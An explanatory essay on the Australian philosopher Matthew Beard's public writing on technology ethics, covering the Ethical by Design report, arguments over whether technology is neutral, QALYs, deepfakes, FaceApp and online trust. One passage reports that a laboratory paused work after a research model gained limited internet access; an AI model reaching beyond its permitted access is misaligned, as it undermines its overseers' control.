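# Matthew Beard's work on technology ethics at The Ethics Centre

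## Who is Matthew Beard, and how does he write about technology for the public?

Matthew Beard is an Australian moral philosopher who wrote and spoke for the general public about the ethics of technology, mostly between 2018 and 2021. His subjects included the data people give to apps, the power of platforms such as Facebook, deepfakes, and the duties of designers. He did this work as a fellow of The Ethics Centre, a not-for-profit organisation in Sydney that publishes articles, holds public events and offers consulting to businesses. Beard wrote the 2018 report *Ethical by Design* with Simon Longstaff, who became the Centre's first executive director in 1991. Several of Beard's articles refer to the report.

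### Career

Matthew Beard worked on the ethics of war before he turned to technology. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists an honours degree in philosophy from the University of Notre Dame Australia in 2010 and a doctorate from the same university in 2014. The Australian Army Research Centre gives the title of his thesis as "War Rights and Military Virtues: A Philosophical Reappraisal of Just War Theory". Just war theory concerns when a state may fight and what its soldiers may do in war. Beard's journal articles from those years deal with preventive war and the education of soldiers, and he has also written on cyberwar, torture and space weapons. In a 2013 paper on a different subject, he replied to the bioethicists Francesca Minerva and Alberto Giubilini, who had argued that killing a newborn is permissible wherever abortion is,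 according to The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinker* (2021) profile of Minerva.

In 2016 the Australasian Association of Philosophy gave Beard its prize for media engagement, citing his "prolific contribution to public philosophy". He was a fellow of The Ethics Centre by October 2018, when he sat on a panel about big tech's moral compass at the Integrity 20 event, and he still introduced himself as one in early 2021, in *Your kids' favourite ethics podcast drops a new season*. As well as writing, he led consulting projects and designed products and services there, according to *Dr Matt Beard*, a biography from IPAA ACT, the Canberra branch of a public administration institute.

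Beard now directs the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship, a leadership programme at the Cranlana Centre for Ethical Leadership, and sits on the National Gallery of Australia's ethics advisory committee, according to CASE's *Dr. Matt Beard*. Technology has become a smaller part of his work. IPAA ACT's biography mentions contributions to national AI ethics policy but doesn't give a date or name a document.

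### Articles, talks and a children's podcast

Nearly all of Beard's technology work falls within two and a half years. The report came out in September 2018, and the Integrity 20 panel followed a month later. On 2 May 2019 The Ethics Centre posted his talk *How to build good technology*, which he gave in Las Vegas at a conference held by the Australian software company Atlassian. That July he wrote about FaceApp, an app that makes faces look older, and in September about the MIT Media Lab taking money from Jeffrey Epstein. A piece on design, commissioned by Atlassian, followed eight days later. He also spoke in 2019 on a panel with the AI researcher Toby Walsh at the UNSW Centre for Ideas' *RoboEthics* event.

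Beard wrote about trust in technology companies in May 2020 and about space that September. In October he was a guest on the AI Asia Pacific Institute's podcast. In February 2021 he published an article on Facebook's removal of Australian news. He also used Spider-Man and deepfakes as material. During the same period he wrote two columns for the magazine *New Philosopher*, one about ethical dilemmas and the other answering children's philosophical questions.

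*Short & Curly*, an ethics podcast from the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, was also made for children. Common Sense Media, which reviews children's media, dates its release to 24 March 2016 and names Carl Smith, Molly Daniels and Beard as hosts. Each episode runs for about twenty minutes and features a "brains trust" of schoolchildren. Listeners pause the recording at several "thinking questions" to talk with whoever is in the room, because, Beard says, ethics is "a team sport". The show covers technology among other subjects, and its description at Metacast, a podcast app, lists trusting robots and colonising other planets alongside banning lollies and eating pets. Several biographies still present Beard as the show's philosopher, but they look out of date, since the current listing at TuneIn gives that role to Eleanor Gordon-Smith.

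### *Ethical by Design*

The Ethics Centre published *Ethical by Design: Principles for Good Technology* in September 2018. Beard and Longstaff wrote it for designers and mean it to cover every kind of artefact, including wheelbarrows and weapons. Its governing principle is "ought before can", which means that being able to build something is no reason to build it. The other seven principles set out what designers should do. They should never make people merely a part of the machine (non-instrumentalism). They should maximise the freedom of those whom a design affects (self-determination), anticipate all its possible uses (responsibility), and do more good than harm while still reducing the harm (net benefit). They should be able to justify any difference in how a product treats different groups (fairness), design with the most vulnerable user in mind (accessibility), and be honest about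 what the product can do and which genuine problem it solves (purpose). The notice for the Las Vegas talk gives the total as seven rather than eight, presumably because it leaves out the governing principle. Beard and Longstaff decline to turn the principles into technical rules because they think rules would encourage compliance instead of responsibility. They instead require designers to show publicly how they have met each principle, or explain why it does not apply.

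Three terms from the report recur in Beard's other work. *Technological instrumentalism* is the view that technology is a value-neutral tool, made good or bad only by its users, and Beard and Longstaff reject it. *Techno-logic* is their word for seeing the world as something to measure, control and use. They take the idea from Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, two twentieth-century critics of technology, and worry most about people applying it to other people. An *affordance* is a feature of a design that invites some uses and discourages others. Here they borrow from Jenny Davis and James Chouinard, who hold that an artefact can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. A cash machine demands a PIN, and tiny, hard-to-find unsubscribe text discourages people from leaving a mailing list.

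The introduction helps to explain why Beard, a specialist in military ethics, turned to phone apps. Beard and Longstaff write that ethical reflection tends to be best on killer robots and nuclear power, because everyone can see the stakes. They wrote the report for cases where the stakes are harder to see. The framework has outlasted Beard's time at The Ethics Centre, which issued a successor on artificial intelligence in May 2026, again with eight principles. The Ethics Centre's *Media Release Ethical by Design AI* (2026) names the ethicist Aubrey Blanche as the new framework's author and describes the core principles as unchanged.

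### How he writes

Beard usually begins with something his readers already know, such as a news story or a film. He then sets aside the worry most people have about it, introduces an idea from philosophy, and ends with a question for the reader. His 2019 article for Atlassian, *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, opens with the meme of a dog drinking coffee in a burning house. His August 2019 address, published as *Courage isn't about facing our fears, it's about facing ourselves*, opens with *The Lion King*.

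His September 2019 article on aged care shows how effective the turn in the middle can be. A royal commission was hearing evidence of neglect and abuse in Australian homes for the elderly, and Beard agrees that this is the urgent matter. But he also describes reading a room of aged care professionals a passage in which Rousseau says that to live is to act and to make full use of one's organs and senses. The audience admired it, as he had. Beard then points out that if this is what living well means, the people in their care cannot do it, and a society that believes this will settle for keeping old people fed and unharmed. He uses the professionals' own agreement as evidence. It is anecdotal and comes from one room, but readers have probably agreed with Rousseau too, so they have to consider how the argument applies to them.

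### An example: space

*Space: the final ethical frontier* (24 September 2020) applies the method to a subject that few readers think affects them. Beard interviews Nikki Coleman, Senior Chaplain Ethicist with the Australian Air Force, and covers six topics in fewer than 1,500 words. He introduces the subject through Kant's remark about the starry heavens above and the moral law within, joking that the two are now in a staring contest.

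Beard starts by asking whether space is an environment. He explains that environmental ethics has encouraged people to see nature as valuable apart from its usefulness to humans, which many Indigenous cultures already believed. Coleman instead calls space a "global commons" that belongs to everyone on the planet and to future generations, so nobody may dump debris there or squander its resources. A crater that no human will ever need still deserves some protection if space has value of its own, but the commons idea only rules out wrongs to other people. Beard does not separate the two ideas, and most of the interview relies on the commons.

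That is certainly true of the part on private companies. Coleman argues that what suits a firm that must return profits may not suit the whole planet. She calls the car that Elon Musk sent into space "the ultimate litter" and objects to his talk of putting 42,000 satellites into low orbit. Beard mentions that the satellites could dramatically improve broadband speeds but doesn't discuss this further. For somebody in a remote town, faster broadband might be the main argument for the satellites, and under his own principle of net benefit Beard would have to weigh it against the debris.

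The discussion of debris is much better because it explains the problems of property and cooperation behind the floating rubbish. Some fragments could stay in orbit for tens of thousands of years, and even a small puncture could threaten lives on the International Space Station. When debris destroys a satellite, it creates more debris, which can destroy further satellites. Specialists call this cascade Kessler syndrome, and Beard suggests that everyone else knows it from the film *Gravity*. Coleman adds that anyone may pick a bottle out of the ocean, but an object in orbit remains the property of the country that launched it, so a volunteer cannot simply remove it. (Strictly, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves ownership as it was before launch and gives jurisdiction to the state that registered the object, but the obstacle to cleaning up is much the same.) This is why she compares debris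 to climate change, as a problem no country can solve alone.

The interview covers war, Beard's own field, in oddly little depth. He sets aside the worry that the militarisation of space is new, since Coleman traces it back to Sputnik. He then observes that civilians and armed forces need much of the same infrastructure in orbit, and that the ethics of war usually rules out attacks on infrastructure when the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. Coleman would argue that a civilian satellite is not a legitimate target, because the civilians who rely on it could suffer catastrophically. Her answer covers the easy case, but Beard does not press her on the harder one he had just raised, a satellite that guides both ambulances and missiles.

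At the end of the interview, Coleman asks whether people would owe anything to microbes on Mars, and then whether they would owe anything to what those microbes might become in millions of years. Beard replies with a joke, welcoming "our new microbial brothers and sisters", but the question deserved a fuller answer. It challenges the idea of a commons, which protects people but not obviously microbes. It also resembles an old dispute about abortion, over whether the potential to become a person gives a being any claim now, and Beard had published on personhood. He could also have drawn on *Ethical by Design*, in which he and Longstaff start from the view that human beings matter in a special way, yet extend non-instrumentalism to ecosystems and some kinds of animal life. A paragraph on where Martian microbes fall between those two commitments would have given readers a position to argue with.

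### Reach and argument

Beard has used this method, or something near it, for software developers, aged care workers, children and the readers of VICE, for whom he explained what Aristotle would have thought about getting high. It assumes no training and presents philosophy as a continuation of conversations people were already having. The 2016 prize recognised his prolific output and engagement, and the awards and chart positions of *Short & Curly* are evidence that families listened, but none of these shows whether the method improves people's reasoning.

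The closing question probably works best on the podcast, where someone else is there to answer it and the listener has been told to press pause. On a web page, the reader is usually alone, and a writer who ends with a question doesn't have to defend an answer. The interview form also allows a guest's views to go unchallenged. In the space article, Beard mostly helps Coleman along, and there is no satellite operator to oppose her, nor a lawyer who thinks a shared satellite is a legitimate target. A reply in a philosophy journal, such as Beard's to Minerva and Giubilini, has to address an opposing argument.

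Shortness alone does not explain this, because the address on courage is also short and contains an argument. Beard presents Aristotle's view that the highest courage belongs to the soldier who freely risks death for honour. He objects that a soldier may be acting from fear of dishonour, and that the society that imposes it may care more about victory than justice. On those terms, he says, a courageous enemy is worse than a cowardly one. He also doubts that death is what people fear most, and says he fears it because he would not see his children grow up. He still ends by asking the audience which rough waters they are avoiding, but by then he has told them what he thinks courage is and why Aristotle's account falls short.

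## Why does he say technology is never neutral?

Most of Beard's writing on technology depends on the claim that tools are never neutral. He makes the case most directly in *With great power comes great responsibility* (2018), which appeared two months after *Ethical by Design*. The piece is credited to The Ethics Centre, but its introduction presents the argument as Beard's. He argues against technological instrumentalism, the view that tools are neutral, and his main example is a gun.

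### Spider-Man and the gun

Beard opens with a scene from the film *The Amazing Spider-Man*, in which Peter Parker has just acquired powers he doesn't yet understand. On the subway his hands stick to a woman's shoulders, and when other passengers push him away he tears off her top. They attack him, and he knocks them unconscious while apologising. Beard compares him to the people behind killer robots, mass data collection and genetic engineering, who also have sudden power and little practice in restraint. He admits that Parker, unlike them, neither sought his powers nor profited from them before learning to use them responsibly.

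The comparison works for responsibility, but it is an odd way to begin an argument against neutrality. Parker's powers are the same on the subway as when he later rescues people. Only Parker changes, so an instrumentalist could tell the same story. Beard's next piece of evidence has much the same problem. In testimony to the US Congress, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, accepts a duty to make sure his company's tools "are used for good". Beard compares this with an internal memo in which a Facebook executive granted that connecting people might help someone find love or help a terrorist plan an attack, and concluded that the company would connect them anyway. Zuckerberg comes across as more responsible than the executive, but he is still talking about tools and how they are used. A company that thinks this way will look for the fault in what people do with its product and may never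 examine the design.

Beard therefore looks at the gun's design. It lets whoever picks it up deal with other people in a new way, as a shooter, and so suggests that role to them. He concludes that a gun "carries a set of ethical claims within it", for instance that it is sometimes good to shoot people. He grants that this claim may be true, but he worries that people often don't notice the values built into the things they use.

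The argument is weakest where it moves from a suggestion to a claim. A ledge at knee height may suggest sitting to a tired walker, but it doesn't claim that sitting is good. A suggestion of this kind is a fact about how an object fits a person's body and purposes, whereas a claim is true or false and somebody has to make it. With a gun, that somebody is the manufacturer, who presumably thought it worthwhile to give people the ability to shoot. But it is still unclear what the claim would be, because two manufacturers could make identical guns while holding different beliefs. One may believe that it is sometimes good to shoot people, and the other that nobody will have to if householders own guns.

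### Where are the values?

Philosophers have argued about this step at length, and the best-known defender of neutrality is Joseph Pitt. In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, Pitt (2014) defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates their actions. A bridge can't endorse anything, so by this definition it has no values of its own. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. People can't do this, so artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that every human decision reflects somebody's values.

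Pitt's test case is a set of low overpasses on Long Island. Langdon Winner, who rejects the idea that technology is neutral, had argued that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep buses, and so the Black New Yorkers who relied on them, from reaching the beaches. Historians dispute the story, though philosophers still use it. Pitt asks his opponents to point to the racism on the blueprint. They can point to the height of the overpass, but he can't see why that number should be a value when the depth of the roadbed isn't. He would presumably ask Beard where in the gun the claim is, and whose claim it is. Pitt observes that a university's football stadium stands for prestige to its president and for a professional career to its players. A gun might likewise mean different things to a farmer, a police officer and a robber.

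Miller answers with a test. He says an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. The bars that divide a city bench into single seats would pass this test if their only purpose is to stop homeless people lying down. But Miller's view of what it is like to hold a gun gives Beard less support. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek had already argued that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman, and Miller doubts that this is true of everyone. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later.

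Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects Pitt's conclusion but finds Miller's reply too weak, because a defender of neutrality can agree that a danger sign needs paint and metal and still deny that the paint and metal have values. He instead attacks the blueprint challenge's assumption that a bridge is only a physical object. Nobody could work out from a hammer's mass and shape alone that it is a bad hammer or a broken one, so a proper description of an artefact has to mention what it is for. Historians and sociologists routinely establish what things are for. If they find that a council put spikes on a bench to keep homeless people off, and that this is what the spikes mostly do, they have identified a value by ordinary empirical research. Heyndels extends the argument to unintended effects, such as an HP camera tracking a white woman's face but not a black man's.

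This is a convincing answer to Pitt, but it supports a weaker claim than Beard's. Heyndels refutes the thesis that artefacts can never embody values. He needs only some examples to do that, and he says that critics of neutrality can accept that other artefacts are neutral. Beard, however, describes technology in general as "loaded with values". To defend that, he would have to show that a teaspoon embodies values, which neither Heyndels nor Miller tries to do. Even guns are a mixed case if one considers, as Heyndels does, both the original purpose and most of the later uses. By that test, a military rifle probably embodies a view about killing, but a starting pistol doesn't.

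Pitt also has a practical worry that people who think machines have values will blame machines for what people do. Miller replies that arms dealers use neutrality to escape blame too, and Heyndels insists that responsibility stays with human beings. Beard would surely agree, since he wants designers to answer for their designs. But he can hold designers responsible without saying that guns contain ethical claims. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), affordances can matter morally even when the object has no intentions. If a design makes some harmful action easy, and its designer could have foreseen this, the designer bears some responsibility. Beard also asks companies to disclose the motives behind a design and who built and owns it, and to measure its harms as well as its benefits. These requests follow from the weaker claim that affordances can matter morally.

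### Efficiency and the like button

Beard (2019) gives a second, more ambitious reason for rejecting neutrality in *Is technology destroying your workplace culture?*, where he argues that all technology encourages techno-logic, and with it a preference for whatever is efficient. His example is the film *Up in the Air*, in which Ryan Bingham flies around America sacking people on behalf of their employers. Research suggests that video calls would be cheaper and more effective, but Bingham objects. Beard concludes that making something efficient sometimes destroys it, and illustrates this by asking readers to imagine going on an efficient date.

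To make an activity efficient, somebody has to decide what counts as its result and then find a way to get that result with less time or money. This does no harm when the result is all that anyone wanted, as with laundry. But time together is much of the point of a date, so cutting the time removes part of the date's purpose. Dismissing an employee is somewhere in between. A video call ends the employment as well as a visit does, but the employee may also be owed a conversation in person. A manager comparing costs won't notice that loss, because nobody counted the conversation as a result.

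Bingham is an awkward example for Beard's argument, though. His job exists because employers would rather pay a stranger to sack their staff than do it themselves, so outsourcing had already removed much of what Beard wants to protect, without any new technology, before anyone proposed a video call. Plenty of technology, such as a guitar, also has little to do with efficiency. Beard has described a real danger in how organisations adopt technology, but it is doubtful that his claim holds for every artefact.

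His argument about Facebook is stronger because he discusses particular features. Liking an article takes one click, while writing a considered response takes effort, and users can do either without opening the article. The feed then refreshes itself and never ends, which moves them on to the next post. Beard concludes that the design favours quick emotional reactions over slow thinking. He connects this to journalism, where editors learned to choose headlines and story lengths that drive engagement, and many people in the industry didn't notice how far their judgement had shifted.

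Unlike the claim about guns, this one is easy to test by changing the design and seeing whether people behave differently. Twitter did this in 2020, when it began asking users whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it. It reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. The users and their values hadn't changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only users matter.

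### A value one can point to

Beard's article on health economics, *How to put a price on a life* (1 May 2020), contains a better reply to Pitt than his gun example does. It explains the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health systems use to compare treatments. On the same day, The Ethics Centre published a piece by Simon Longstaff about the economist Gigi Foster, who had used QALYs on television to argue that Australia's lockdown might be taking as much life as it saved.

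A year in full health counts as 1 quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and a year in worse health counts as less. Beard imagines a patient who has chemotherapy for five years, with full mobility but severe pain, some difficulty with everyday activities and mild mental health problems, and gives each year a score of 0.55. Five years at 0.55 come to 2.75 QALYs. If the treatment costs $110,000, and the patient would have died immediately without it, each QALY costs $110,000 ÷ 2.75, or $40,000.

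Beard tells readers to multiply the cost by the score, which is wrong, and the mistake matters. Multiplying gives $60,500. Now suppose a better drug at the same price raises the score to 0.9. The patient gains 4.5 QALYs and the true cost of each falls to about $24,400, but on Beard's method the figure rises to $99,000. The method would make a treatment look worse the more good it did. (Strictly, one divides by the QALYs gained over the alternative. A patient who would have lived one year at 0.4 without treatment gains 2.35, at about $46,800 each.)

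The error doesn't damage his main argument, which is that QALYs look neutral and mathematical but contain assumptions about what full health is. He quotes Cathy O'Neil, a critic of automated decision-making, who calls algorithms "opinions written in code". Pitt wanted someone to point to the value on the blueprint, and here one can point to the 0.55, because somebody had to decide how bad severe pain is compared with losing the use of one's legs. Adding up the years involves another value, since the method gives priority to whichever patient stands to gain more healthy years. If two people with COVID-19 need the same ventilator, a young, healthy patient will nearly always get priority over an elderly one with early dementia. Beard also cites the philosopher and doctor Bryan Mukandi, who argues that poor health often results from past injustice. Type 2 diabetes is more common among people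 on low incomes, so a system that marks patients down for having it may penalise them twice.

Pitt could still say that the opinion belongs to the health economists and that the formula only records it. That reply is harder to defend when software makes the choice. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) point out that Pitt himself ties values to decisions, and that he says bridges and razors don't embody values because they don't decide anything. An AI agent, however, ranks options and picks one. They also cite experiments with text-based games, in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. Pitt might answer that the ranking is still the designers' own, but he could no longer rely on the claim that artefacts don't choose. A QALY table is more like a bridge, because a committee has to apply it,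 but a hospital program that used the table to allocate beds would be more like an AI agent.

Beard offers a needs-based approach as the alternative, and describes it as first come, first served. Whoever reaches the hospital first and needs a ventilator gets one. This still rations ventilators, but by time of arrival instead of expected benefit. Time of arrival is also unfair, because it depends on who lives near a hospital, who owns a car and who can leave work when they feel ill, so the rule could bring back the very disadvantage that Mukandi describes. The rule also isn't really based on need, since a needs-based rule would put the sickest patient first.

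Beard's deeper point is that using QALYs takes scarcity for granted, when a society could instead demand enough ventilators for everyone. This has some force as an argument about budgets, made years before an epidemic, but it gives no guidance to a doctor on a night when the ventilators have run out. Budgets are limited too, as Beard recognises at the start of the article, where he asks how many lives the money for women's shelters would save if it went to hospital beds or rural mental health. Answering that requires a way to compare different benefits. QALYs are one way, and their critics have to propose another or accept that people will make the comparison without stating the values behind it.

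### Deepfakes and the prior question

In July 2019 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives asked Facebook, Twitter and Google how they would deal with deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, before the 2020 election. In *To fix the problem of deepfakes we must treat the cause*, Beard (2019) considered the question fair but too narrow. Platforms had already tried to detect and remove pornographic deepfakes, and he expected people to find a way around each new method. He also had a philosophical objection to relying on a technical fix. Deepfakes appeal to a wish to bend the world to our will, in this case by making another person's image move and speak as we like, and asking for an app to fix the problem relies on the same wish. He wanted people to ask why anyone had thought the tool was a good idea.

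His best example is DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. Beard writes that its creator cancelled the launch for fear of misuse, but the app was already on sale when he withdrew it in June 2019. Copies continued to circulate, which strengthens Beard's case. Beard couldn't think of a legitimate use for the app, and he called the creator's regret "the conscience of hindsight".

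The prior question works well for DeepNude because the app had only one function, so nothing else could justify it. It would also pass Miller's test for embodying a value. The question is less useful for face-swapping software in general. The comedian and filmmaker Jordan Peele used the technique to make Barack Obama appear to say things he hadn't said, as a warning about deepfakes. Beard cites the video himself, but still says nobody should have developed deepfake software. Even a good answer to the prior question doesn't remove software that people already have.

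Australian law has since gone further than he might have expected. In 2024 Parliament made it a federal crime to share sexual images of adults without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the offender also made the image. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women. Two months later the online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that a company behind several popular "nudify" services had blocked Australian users after a formal warning. These successors of DeepNude had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia.

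These measures deal with people who share images and firms that respond to warnings, but the government has also proposed acting against the tools themselves. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* lists a new power for eSafety to make online services remove specific nudify apps and websites. This is close to Beard's view of DeepNude because it treats the product as the problem, whoever uses it. The wider reform has been slow. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* was still an exposure draft in September 2026, about seven years after Beard's article. In eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant expects a duty of care to strengthen protection but warns that no single regulation will remove every harm at once.

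Platforms have acted too, usually after the harm was done. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a nudify app that had repeatedly advertised on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 X restricted its chatbot, Grok, after users had used it to undress women and children in large numbers of photographs and several governments had objected. The Grok episode fits Beard's complaint about hindsight almost exactly. It also exposes a gap in any law aimed at nudify apps. Grok is a general-purpose assistant with many legitimate uses, so a regulator can't order its removal on the ground that it has none.

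Detection has done less than law because even perfect detection of sexual deepfakes would leave most of the harm in place. A schoolgirl whose classmates pass around a fake nude is humiliated whether or not they know it is fake. Beard didn't give this reason; he expected forgers to evade detection. Detection does help platforms find copies to take down, but exposing a sexual deepfake doesn't remove much of its power, as it might with a fake speech by a president. Law has punished some offenders and made some services harder to reach, which is roughly what Beard expected when he predicted that regulation would "go a long way" with immediate harms. The cause he wanted to treat, a whole society's attachment to control, is so broad that it is hard to say what treating it would involve.

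### Is AI inevitable?

Beard complains in the same article that people treat technological development as inevitable, and so try only to limit the risks. He had made the point more fully in The Ethics Centre's Spider-Man article. He writes there that people cultivate "a false sense of powerlessness" when they tell each other that AI will surpass human intelligence and take all their jobs. People design technology, he argues, and they remain in control of how it develops.

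Here Beard confuses forecasting something with declaring that nothing can be done about it. People often make forecasts so that someone will act on them. The Dutch, for example, build sea dikes because they expect floods. Beard should instead object to the further step from "this will happen if nobody intervenes" to "nobody can intervene".

The events of late 2026 show that AI companies, at least, can intervene in their own work and slow it down. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that his company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and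 alignment. The delay was voluntary, and no incident had prompted it.

Slowing down may not achieve much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Competitors keep working in the meantime. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a company stopped alone for that long, it would probably lose most of its lead and others would build what it had declined to.

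The sense of powerlessness is partly accurate. Beard's "we" is society, or the whole species, and AI development would stop if everyone agreed to stop it. But no single person or company can bring that about, and each can reasonably say that its own restraint will change little while the others carry on. Still, Beard has a point, because this belief helps to make itself true. Each laboratory continues partly because it expects the rest to continue, and the more often people call the outcome inevitable, the more reasonable that expectation becomes. Giving up the belief would not be enough, however, because a laboratory that stopped would still need some assurance that its rivals had stopped too.

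## Who is responsible when people trade data and trust for convenience?

In his articles on FaceApp, trust and Facebook's news ban, Beard blames the companies but also expects a good deal of their users. Someone about to upload a photo to an app can say, as an AI laboratory with rivals can, that holding back will change little.

### FaceApp and the dissidents

The face-ageing app FaceApp went viral in July 2019. Then people read its terms of use, which seemed to give the company broad rights over their photographs. The developer was Russian, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, asked the FBI to investigate. In *Should you be afraid of apps like FaceApp?*, Beard agrees that the company gave users little reason for confidence, but thinks most of the coverage missed the biggest ethical risk.

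Beard imagines willingly giving FaceApp his photo. The company adds it to millions of others and sells the collection to a buyer, who uses it to train facial recognition software that helps track down political dissidents in Russia. Beard asks how far he would be responsible for oppression on the other side of the world. He borrows his answer from climate ethics, where some philosophers hold that people shouldn't make a problem worse even if their own actions can't change the outcome. The company might have sold the collection without his photo, but he doesn't think that justifies contributing it.

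Beard then says this chain of events is really unlikely. FaceApp would be more likely to use the photos to improve its own software, or perhaps to train AI that makes deepfakes. He is troubled that the truth would hardly have mattered. Millions of people had uploaded their faces before journalists raised the alarm, and he suspects that others read the warnings and then installed the app to see what the fuss was about.

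No such sale by FaceApp has come to light, but photographs of faces were already reaching surveillance companies by other routes. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of ten million photographs of about 100,000 people that it had gathered from the web. The Financial Times had reported that its users included two Chinese companies that supplied surveillance equipment to officials in Xinjiang. In *Large-scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society*, published at The Conversation, Lazar and Benn (2020) called for a moratorium on face surveillance in Australia. They pointed to China's use of it against the Uighurs, and to Australian police officers who had tried Clearview AI, a service built on photos from public websites. Beard was right about the danger, but a person who avoided FaceApp could still end up in a facial recognition database, because MS-Celeb-1M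 and Clearview AI both used photos from the web.

### Does one photograph matter?

The principle Beard borrows has a gap. If my action can't change the outcome, it is hard to see how it makes the problem worse. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made this point in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), which asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He considers a long list of moral principles and finds none that shows it is, because his drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any climate harm. He thinks his real duty is to press governments to act. A FaceApp user could likewise upload the photo and campaign for better privacy law.

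Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives Beard some support. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, most customers change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so on average each purchase causes one chicken's death. Similarly, a company might sell photos of faces in batches of ten million, with each batch leading to 100 wrongful arrests. Each person who uploads a photo would then have a one in ten million chance of completing a batch, and so an expected share of 1/100,000 of an arrest. That expected harm is tiny, as is the benefit of seeing oneself with wrinkles.

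The sum works only if every batch does as much harm as the last. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes roughly as much warming as the one before it, but training data has diminishing returns. If 100,000 people's faces are enough to build a useful system, the ten-millionth face adds almost nothing, so the climate analogy overstates the uploader's guilt.

Julia Nefsky, who criticised Kagan's argument, comes closest to the principle Beard needs. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference by itself. It can do so only if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. On this account, refusing FaceApp in its first days might have helped to stop the craze. Once the company had millions of faces, one more refusal could do little to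 deny it a training set. Beard himself says it was already too late, which weakens the obligation he has just defended.

His argument would be much stronger for data about other people. About 300,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz whose maker passed data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook let the quiz collect information about their friends too. The quiz may have collected data on as many as 87 million people, or nearly 300 for each person who installed it, which is not a negligible contribution. But hardly any of those users knew what they were handing over, so it is hard to blame them for much.

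What users know is also a problem for how Beard divides responsibility between them and designers. He is "pulled in two directions", since designers remove the steps that would make people stop and think, but they do it partly because people want them to. He calls this a Faustian pact, in which users accept things that are bad for them so long as they are fun. But Faust knew what he was selling, while Beard says in the same article that people will pay any price provided that it "is hidden from us". Users who don't know what they are giving up haven't really agreed to give it up.

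*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, tested how much people read of the terms they accept online. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that needed about half an hour. The terms of service said that users would give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the participants missed it. Most of the responsibility lies with the designers, even if Beard might call the users lazy. Nobody has half an hour for every app, and only the company is certain to know what its terms contain.

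### Implied and genuine trust

Beard (2020) distinguishes *implied trust* from *genuine trust* in *Big tech's Trojan Horse to win your trust*. People show implied trust when they act as if they trust a service because it is convenient, whatever they think of it. Genuine trust is a considered belief that a company's interests align with one's own and that it wants to take care of its users. Beard argues that technology companies have been able to rely on implied trust, and so have had little reason to develop the habits that would make them trustworthy.

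Beard's most striking example is Jason Dalton, an Uber driver in Kalamazoo, Michigan, who murdered six people during a night's work in 2016. People kept booking rides after news broke that the killer might be driving for Uber. One passenger even asked Dalton whether he was the murderer, then took the ride. Beard concludes that convenience had won people's trust despite a real threat to life. But people don't usually ask a driver they trust whether he is a murderer. The passenger may have thought that, with so many drivers in the city, this one was probably harmless. The story shows how much risk people will take for a cheap ride home, but they can take that risk without trusting the driver.

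The second example has a similar problem. In a 2018 YouGov survey for the Huffington Post, 66% of Facebook users said they had little or no trust in how the platform used their data. They kept using it, and Beard counts this as implied trust. Most philosophers would call it reliance. Annette Baier drew the distinction in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with the story of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they relied on his habits, not on his concern for them. People can likewise rely on Facebook to deliver their messages without trusting it. Calling this trust credits the company with something that two thirds of the surveyed users said they had little or none of.

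Beard needs more than reliance, though, because he says that customers who signed up for convenience often end up feeling "duped, exploited or betrayed". Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) explains how that can happen. She holds that trust and distrust both involve believing that someone has a commitment. We trust them if we rely on them to meet it, and distrust them if we don't. Facebook makes commitments about data in its policies, and it would wrong its users by breaking them, even the 66% who presumably didn't rely on it to keep them. Hawley's standard is also more realistic than Beard's, because a listed company can keep its commitments even if it never wants to take care of anybody.

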